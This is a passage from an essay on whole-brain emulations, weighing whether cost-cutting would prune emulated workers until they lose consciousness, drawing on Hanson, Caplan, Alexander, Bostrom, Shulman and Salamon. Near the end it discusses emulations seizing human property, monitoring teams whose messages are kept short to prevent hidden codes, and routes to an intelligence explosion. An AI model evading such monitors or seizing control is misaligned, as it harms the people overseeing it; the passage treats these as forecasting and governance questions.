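The biggest problem for the workspace theory is that the prefrontal cortex showed no response when the picture disappeared. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and electrodes elsewhere picked up responses when they vanished. The biggest problem for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchrony, though this result is less secure because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. The theory's supporters also need to explain why information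 about a face's direction faded from the back of the cortex after half a second, when people presumably still saw which way it was turned.

Ferrante and colleagues didn't conclude that either theory was right. They point out that supporters of either theory could change their minds about which brain areas matter while keeping its mathematical or computational core. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since published plans for further tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

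Even with a clear winner, the operator wouldn't have learned whether a pruned lawyer is conscious. Everyone in the experiment was awake and saw the pictures clearly, so the researchers were comparing conscious experiences with each other, not with the absence of consciousness. The results give some reason to think people can see which way a face is turned without the prefrontal cortex representing it, but they don't show that a lawyer with no prefrontal cortex would see anything.

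Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think it is hard to distinguish between theories with experiments like this one because so many theories make the same predictions. They also describe a proposal by Bjorn Merker that places the core of the conscious state in the upper brainstem and nearby structures, with the cortex supplying much of the content. If Merker is right, the lawyer could still be conscious after an operator removed most of her cortex. A gap that matters more for her welfare is that at most 6 of the 57 experiments in their sample involved pleasant or unpleasant content, so this research is little help in judging whether she would suffer.

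A cautious operator could remove only the parts that no leading theory treats as necessary. The cerebellum would probably qualify, but the large savings are in the cortex, where the theories disagree about which parts are necessary.

### Experience, unity and a life worth having

People who fear that emulations will be hollowed out may mean any of three losses. The lawyer might stop having experiences. She might still have experiences but no longer be one subject, if her visual areas felt something that the areas controlling her speech and plans never received. Or she might remain a single conscious person with very little worth having in her life.

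It matters which of these has happened. If the lawyer has no experiences, nobody is left to mistreat, but anyone who hoped to live on as that copy has not survived. If she has lost her unity, the part of her that answers questions may honestly report feeling fine when another part does not feel fine. If her life has merely become empty, her employer could improve it by giving her an evening off.

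Pruning could cause any of these losses. The tweaks that worry Alexander, a permanent stimulant and a reward centre under the employer's control, leave the whole brain in place, so they mainly threaten how worthwhile the em's life is. On Slate Star Codex, though, Alexander presents the worry as a doubt about experience, saying he isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". But a person with toothache is conscious of the pain without doing anything interesting with that consciousness.

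Alexander adds that, if employers used the reward centres generously, this world would at best be a lesser version of one that turned everything into pure pleasure. That is a consolation only if the workers feel the pleasure, so he seems to assume they are conscious after all. He also says that their thought processes would be no different from those in an economy of pure algorithms. If this were literally true, it would be a good reason to doubt that they were conscious. But a worker on a stimulant still has a human brain, which could produce the same contracts as an algorithm while working very differently inside.

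In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson responds to the complaint about worth by suggesting that Alexander prefers leisure so strongly that he can't see people absorbed in their work as human, conscious or morally valuable. Hanson finds this hard to accept, since most of the people we admire most are workaholics. He is right that a life full of work can be a good one. But the workaholics we admire could come to hate their jobs and leave, whereas an employer who controls a worker's reward centre can make any job feel wonderful to her. Her enjoyment is then poor evidence that the life suits her. Hanson doubts that such workers would be the most productive. If he is right, they are less likely to exist, but any who did exist would be no better off.

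The worst outcome might be a mind that loses the good parts of its experience and keeps the bad ones. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines could have all kinds of defects, feel those defects, and have no representative on an ethics committee. A pruned lawyer who could no longer enjoy music or think about her friends might still feel frustrated every time she lost her place in a sentence.

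### Deciding what to do without an answer

Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of brain emulation, told Gizmodo that, to be safe, it might be best to assume that any emulated system could have the same mental processes as the thing it emulates. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a similar principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which a virtual mouse would deserve roughly the same care as a real one. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he adds that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers would have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch them off, and it is unclear whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version.

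Sandberg's rule needs some adjustment for a pruned lawyer, who lacks some of what the original had. If her employer followed it literally, he would have to worry about pain even in a copy with no pain circuits. It seems more reasonable to treat her like a person missing the same parts and, if no such person exists, to assume she can feel anything her remaining parts might support.

Even a small chance of consciousness matters when there are so many copies. Suppose the operator thinks there is one chance in ten that copies pruned in a certain way feel anything, and runs a million of them for an hour each. The expected amount of experience is 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. (The real amount would be either nothing or a million hours, because identical copies are presumably all conscious or all not.)

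Assuming that emulations are conscious is cautious in some decisions and risky in others. It protects existing copies from cruelty. But if people replace whole minds with pruned ones on this assumption and it is wrong, the world could be left with no conscious beings.

Hanson leaves the question aside. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, he says our only data about consciousness seem to be that many of us feel compelled to believe we are conscious now. Emulations would feel the same compulsion, everyone else would be unsure whether they were conscious, and Hanson can't imagine what further data could settle it. He doesn't think this affects his forecast, since employers today don't know, and don't need to know, whether their staff's motives are real or fake.

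This works for complete emulations, but a pruned copy might not claim to feel anything, and voters or courts might refuse to protect it for that reason. Whether it feels anything, or at least whether it claims to, could then affect how society develops, which is what Hanson is forecasting.

Mandelbaum also suggested that uploads without feelings might have no motives. Hanson answered that they would still act like the originals. A commenter who had studied with Mandelbaum objected that Mandelbaum meant models that copy only the brain's wiring, which might behave differently from the original, so that the upload of an energetic person might act like a "sickly sloth". If feelings help to motivate people, an employer who removed them would see output fall and have a reason to restore them, but only the ones that help with the job.

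Caplan argues on Econlib that Hanson doesn't really leave the question aside, because *The Age of Em* tacitly assumes that ems are just as human as its readers. He points out that Hanson writes very little about biological humans and calls the ems our "descendants". He thinks a truly agnostic author would have given each group half the book. Hanson replied that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said that nobody could read a book that replaced "people" with "machines that act like humans" on every page, and that little happens to biological humans in the year or two that the em era lasts. Caplan answered that biological humans become fabulously rich almost overnight, which deserves a few chapters, and that ignoring them makes sense only if the ems are conscious.

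Hanson's defence of his language is reasonable, since an economist can describe what workers do without a theory of what they feel. But his book advises readers who dislike the em world to look at it from the point of view of its residents and "see what they enjoy". This is hard to reconcile with neutrality about whether they enjoy anything, so Caplan seems to be right about the book's value judgements, if not its economics. Caplan's own position is less well supported. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he asks why mere simulations would be conscious, but Chalmers has offered an answer for complete simulations.

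Tom West, commenting on Caplan's review, suggested that engineers could avoid the problem by keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. West thought that anyone able to emulate a brain would know far more about it than we do and could experiment on unlimited copies. But the experimenters would still need a way to tell when they had succeeded, because a copy that no longer said it was conscious might have lost either its experience or only the ability to mention it.

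## Forecasting how far competition would reduce emulated minds

Workers could stop being conscious without anyone setting out to remove their self-awareness. It might happen through ordinary cost-cutting, one faculty at a time, if firms that declined to cut went out of business. People who fear this outcome rely on four premises:

1. Wages are close to subsistence, so an emulation that costs more to run than its rivals can't pay for its own hardware.
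2. A lineage that does the same work for slightly less therefore displaces the others.
3. Removing faculties that a job doesn't need, or turning them down, produces such savings and keeps producing them.
4. Nothing stops the process before it removes whatever makes the workers conscious.

If all four are true, the economy ends up growing with nobody in it.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Bostrom imagines emulations that stop doing their own arithmetic, then their writing and finally their decision-making, because specialised modules do each of these more cheaply. Emulations that keep doing everything themselves are gradually outcompeted. The result is a rich and complex society with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome, but thinks we have no good reason to be confident that it won't happen. Shulman thinks that enough of the risky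 alterations he worries about could produce a population that both earlier humans and earlier emulations would have considered worthless.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes the same process in a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the workers with robots, the inventor with a search algorithm and the chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. Eventually its shareholders are automated banks, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies like it. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy" and credits the idea to the writer Nick Land. He imagines a spectrum from today's world to that one, with ems who have leisure part of the way along and ems without leisure further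 on. Heavily tweaked ems are so near the end that he sees almost no interesting difference between them and the Ascended Economy.

### How much slack wages leave

Hanson largely accepts the first two premises, since he forecasts low wages himself, but it matters how low they are. According to a 2016 review of his book on the blog Bayesian Investor, he seems to hint at wages 50 per cent above subsistence rather than 1 per cent. His published estimate allows for even higher wages, up to about four times the cost of hardware and utilities.

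Suppose wages settle at *m* times the cost of the cheapest workers. If a pruned mind does the same work as a whole mind for a fraction *c* of the cost, the wage falls to *m* × *c* times the cost of a whole mind. A whole mind can still cover its costs if *m* × *c* is at least 1, so it can survive as long as pruning cuts costs by no more than a fraction 1 − 1/*m*.

| Wage, as a multiple of the cheapest worker's cost | Largest saving by rivals that a whole mind could survive |
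|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |

With a 1 per cent margin, almost any successful cut would drive whole minds out of the market. With Hanson's factor of four they seem fairly safe, but much of that factor may not be spare. An em who works twelve hours a day costs two units per hour worked, so a wage of four units is only twice the cost, and a rival that saved more than half would drive that em out of the market. A margin also lasts only while something, such as an agreement among clans, keeps newcomers from undercutting the wage.

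The second premise depends on how cheaper workers spread. If a lineage with a 10 per cent cost advantage grew only by reinvesting its savings once a month, it would take about 131 months to grow from one worker in a million to half the workforce. It could spread much faster, because an employer can erase one lawyer and load another onto the same hardware within minutes. A cheaper mind could take over an industry as quickly as employers came to trust it, which might be very quickly for checking standard contracts and more slowly for jobs where clients care whom they deal with.

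### Old software without its source code

Hanson's main disagreement is with the third premise. He told Gizmodo that human ability comes from "a vast storehouse of tricks" we have inherited, not from a few general algorithms. In his 2016 email debate with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code. Object code is the instructions a machine runs, without the annotated source code that programmers wrote. Even someone with dozens of such programs, all doing similar jobs, would struggle to work out a general design from them.

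Smigrodzki thought this was a poor analogy. Old programs use many different languages and structures, while human brains are all minor variations on one plan. The sciences that describe brains play the role of comments in source code, and they would have advanced enormously by the time anyone could build an emulation. Programmers also write financial software in great detail, whereas a brain organises itself from relatively few principles plus experience, so engineers might need to learn only those principles. Smigrodzki took limb implants as evidence that the brain is modular, and he pointed out that operators would have access to the state of every cell. He expected them to isolate and protect an em's most important memories and attitudes, then delete the rest of what had built up.

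Hanson answered that some software learns from data too, and that dozens of old statistical programs would be just as hard to understand from their object code. Nobody knows whether the brain works by a few principles without also needing masses of other details, or whether all its parts use the same "language". He also asked whether Smigrodzki believed in software rot, the tendency of programs to become harder to change as they age. Programmers try to reverse this by restructuring old systems, but doing so is very hard and has had limited success.

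Hanson has the stronger argument about access. An engineer with a program's object code can also read every instruction in it but may still not understand what the program does. But his analogy is more convincing for redesigning a brain than for pruning one. A programmer who doesn't understand an old program can run it on typical inputs, see which parts never run and delete them. Software tools can do this for compiled programs, and the usual danger is that a rare input will need one of the deleted parts.

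In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon agrees that the brain looks like spaghetti code that nobody designed for easy improvement, but argues that people could improve it as evolution did, by trying variations. They could then copy a successful variation onto all the available hardware. The brain's complexity would slow this search and cause more failures, but it is little reason to expect the search to fail altogether.

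### If most of a brain can go

Hanson guesses that many jobs would allow cuts of 50 to 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with his doubts about how modular the brain is. The third premise depends on which of the two is right.

If the brain's parts are tightly interconnected, operators can remove few of them cleanly, so the savings are small and the third premise is mostly false. If the brain consists of separate modules that are mostly idle, the premise is true on a very large scale. If a rival cut costs by 50 per cent, whole minds could survive only if wages were at least twice the cheapest worker's cost. A 90 per cent cut would require wages at least ten times that cost.

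Hanson could say that complexity limits what engineers can add or rearrange but not what they can remove. This would be consistent, but it would concede the third premise, because minds can erode through removals alone. His forecast of recognisable minds would then depend on the fourth premise and on most cuts removing redundant ways of doing the same things.

### Which features would last

Hanson expects ems to lose inclinations before they lose capacities, and this seems likely for practical reasons. An operator might weaken the lawyer's interest in art with one adjustment, but removing her ability to appreciate art would require finding the mental machinery behind it. She probably also uses some of that machinery to notice when a page of a contract looks wrong.

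He also expects the most entrenched features to be those that humans share with most mammals and those that support social life. Old features are hard to remove because evolution has had a long time to build other things on top of them. Fear and attachment to companions, for example, probably affect nearly everything a mammal learns. Social features are hard to remove because colleagues rely on them. An em who could no longer tell when a colleague was annoyed would disrupt a whole team, even if she checked contracts perfectly.

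In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, an essay from the same year as his book, Hanson (2016) expects engineers to look mainly for modifications that make ems more productive in existing jobs and social relations. Most changes would be small, so minds, jobs and relationships would gradually change together. Minds could still end up far from human nature, without anyone noticing a worker who seemed much odder than the one before. If each change preserved 99 per cent of some feature, 37 per cent of it would remain after 100 changes and less than 1 per cent after 500.

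Some workers are also more likely than others to keep their social features. A trunk needs them for its marriage, its colleagues and its reputation, but spurs do most of the work, and a spur that spends its only hour alone with one document needs them much less.

Operators cutting costs would have reason to remove whatever makes an emulated worker conscious only if it is expensive to run and the job can be done without it, though they might also remove it by accident. The small structures that keep the cortex awake seem fairly safe, because they are cheap to run and the worker needs them. Nobody knows whether the same is true of everything else that consciousness requires. The connections that integrate a mind may be at greater risk, because long-distance connections take up communication capacity between chips and a job may not need all of them. A lawyer checking a lease, for example, seldom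 needs her memories of her father to reach her sense of humour.

Bostrom considers two reasons why full minds might survive. First, mental modules might have to be tailored to one another, so a bundle of roughly human size could be the most efficient. He sees no compelling reason to count on this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Second, humour, music and poetry might survive because they demonstrate qualities that are hard to observe directly, as a peacock's tail does. But emulations don't reproduce sexually, and an auditor who could inspect a mind might certify its qualities with less effort than it would take to display them through poetry.

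### Whether a year or two is a short time

Hanson guesses that the em era would last a year or two. A typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so it would experience one to two thousand years in that time. The speed of some processes that could erode minds depends on this experienced time, while the speed of others depends on calendar time.

Brain research would proceed mostly at the ems' speed. A million copies of the lawyer, each working twelve hours a day, would do about 4.4 billion hours of work in a subjective year, which would take less than nine hours of calendar time. On the earlier figures, a trial of a thousand changes takes about 6.3 million hours, so the copies could complete roughly 700 such trials in that year.

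Caplan used the difference between em time and calendar time to challenge Hanson's hope that ems would leave humans' property alone. On Econlib, he calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent. That requires about 100 generations in a year. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would go through 40 generations of 25 subjective years, which gives 18 per cent. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Caplan replied by asking again whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why.

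The same arithmetic applies to pruning. If the chance that somebody discovers a large and profitable cut is 10 per cent per subjective century, it rises to 65 per cent over ten centuries and 88 per cent over twenty. Even a late discovery would affect an enormous number of lives, because a trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed would together live more than 80 trillion subjective years in the final calendar month.

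Building factories takes calendar time, so the shortness of the era matters more for competition between countries than for competition between firms within a country. If economies double every month, they go through twelve doublings in a year. If one of two equal countries bans pruning and its growth rate falls by a tenth, its rival will be about 2.3 times as large after a year, which is uncomfortable but not crushing. If the ban halves its growth rate, its rival will be 64 times as large. A short era could therefore save a country whose ban slowed growth only slightly, but it would do little to stop a discovery from spreading through the firms of a country that allowed pruning.

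### Copying docile people

Caplan forecasts that employers would copy the most robot-like people, which requires no operations on anyone's brain. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he told Hanson that the whole analysis "hinges on which people get emulated". He also expects humans to own the ems, because most people and most legal systems wouldn't regard them as human. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones, because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them.

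Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em* against this picture. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan concluded that such ems would have no reason to form clans, would hardly ever disagree with each other and would lack much "personality" in a human sense. He judged Hanson 80 per cent wrong. Hanson went through the same list in *Caplan Debate Status* and put the figure at 63 per cent, with half of those errors depending on ems being literally robot-like.

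Hanson doesn't deny that ems would be more submissive and hard-working than people today, but he points out that these traits have already varied a lot. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He also argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect their copies to be treated well or be killed against their will.

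Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether fear makes people work better. Hanson thinks that threats of pain motivate only the most routine and physical labour, and that torturing the world's few hundred most productive people wouldn't get more out of them. Caplan replies that the research behind this covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists weren't free to quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of execution. That is only one case, and they may have had other reasons to work hard, such as patriotism. Caplan's better point is that punishment fails when bosses can't tell who is slacking, but an employer with a thousand copies of the same worker would know very well what she could do.

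Employers would have trouble finding people who were both extremely docile and extremely talented. Suppose a job needs a talent found in one person in 100,000. If employers also want a degree of docility found in one person in 100, and the two traits are unrelated, about 800 of the world's 8 billion people qualify. If they want a degree of docility found in one person in 10,000, only about 8 do. Eight people might be enough to fill one profession with copies, but employers would have less choice over their other traits.

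Caplan's ems would be docile but still whole human minds, with the personalities of the very obedient workaholics they were copied from. His forecast is therefore mainly about who gets copied and who owns the copies. It describes a world of conscious slaves, which might be worse than a world with no conscious beings. The workers' docility would also make pruning easier, because they would be the least likely to object.

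### Emulation as a passing stage

Salamon and Shulman doubt that an economy of emulations would last long enough to settle into any of these patterns. Salamon argues in her talk that emulation is not a stable state, because if human researchers can build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), emulated researchers can build it faster. The stable outcomes she lists are totalitarianism, human extinction and a controlled or uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. She still thinks emulation probably improves our chances. A project four years ahead of its rivals could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, giving them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

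Hanson agrees that ems would go on developing ordinary robots, which might eventually do nearly every job better and end the em era. He expects that by then engineers would also have learned to separate useful parts of em brains, and that robot builders would include similar parts in their machines because they fitted easily into the em economy. Hanson considers this mildly good news because more of our minds and institutions would carry over into the next era. This outcome is also very close to Bostrom's society of modules, which has nobody in it. Both descriptions could be right, because laws, firms and parts of human minds might all outlast the people they came from.

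Ordinary AI has already advanced much further than Hanson expected. If it reaches human level before anyone emulates a human brain, the em era might never begin, and the economy could still reach the far end of Alexander's spectrum.

Hanson also promises little about the long run. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he told Alexander that it was quite reasonable to worry about what we would lose, and he told Caplan that he could say little about what would follow the em era. His forecast of recognisable minds covers the early part of the era, while Alexander worries mostly about where it leads. Their real disagreement is about speed, because Alexander expects the first drastic tweaks within minutes and Hanson expects a long series of small ones.

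### What global coordination could change

Shulman thinks that only global governance could stop these pressures, because a country that restrained them on its own would risk being overtaken by others. He uses Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which need not be a dictatorship. Because a singleton would have no outside rivals, it could limit copying or ban dangerous experiments on emulations without being overtaken, even if these rules made its economy less productive.

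Bostrom suggests taxing emulations that outsource their faculties and subsidising those that keep them. If a pruned lawyer costs 0.6 units an hour and a whole one costs 1, a tax of 0.4 units an hour on the pruned one would remove its price advantage. Employers could still use pruned workers where the savings exceeded the tax.

Emulations could make such a world easier to govern, because the tested police and joint inspection teams that Shulman describes could work globally. He imagines as many as one monitor for every other resident. Each member of a joint team could independently alert the world to a violation. The team's messages would be public, and they would be kept short to prevent hidden codes.

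Assigning each resident a full-time monitor would use half of all the hardware that runs minds. Monitoring only the one worker in a thousand who alters brains for a living would use about a tenth of 1 per cent, but it would miss anyone who experimented in secret on a stolen copy.

The timing may be harder than the monitoring. Shulman thinks emulations would probably try to form a singleton, because they too would have a lot to lose from unrestrained competition. But competition might first leave them with quite inhuman values, which the singleton would then preserve. He therefore suggests putting a lot of effort into selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) says it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal to the existing order or to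 humanity, and humane. An employer looking for Caplan's docile workers would also want stability and loyalty, but might not pay extra for humaneness.

### When each forecast would be right

- Hanson's ems stay recognisably human if large cuts rarely pay or wages leave enough slack to absorb them, and if the era ends before the small changes add up.
- The empty economy that Alexander and Bostrom describe arrives if cuts or replacement modules keep paying, the work doesn't depend on whatever consciousness requires, and nobody enforces a limit.
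- Caplan's docile workers fill the economy if humans own the ems and can find enough people who are both obedient and talented.
- Emulation is a passing stage, as Salamon and Shulman expect, if people or emulations build more capable AI before competition has had time to reshape the ems.
- Shulman's global authority preserves human values if it forms while the emulations still have them.
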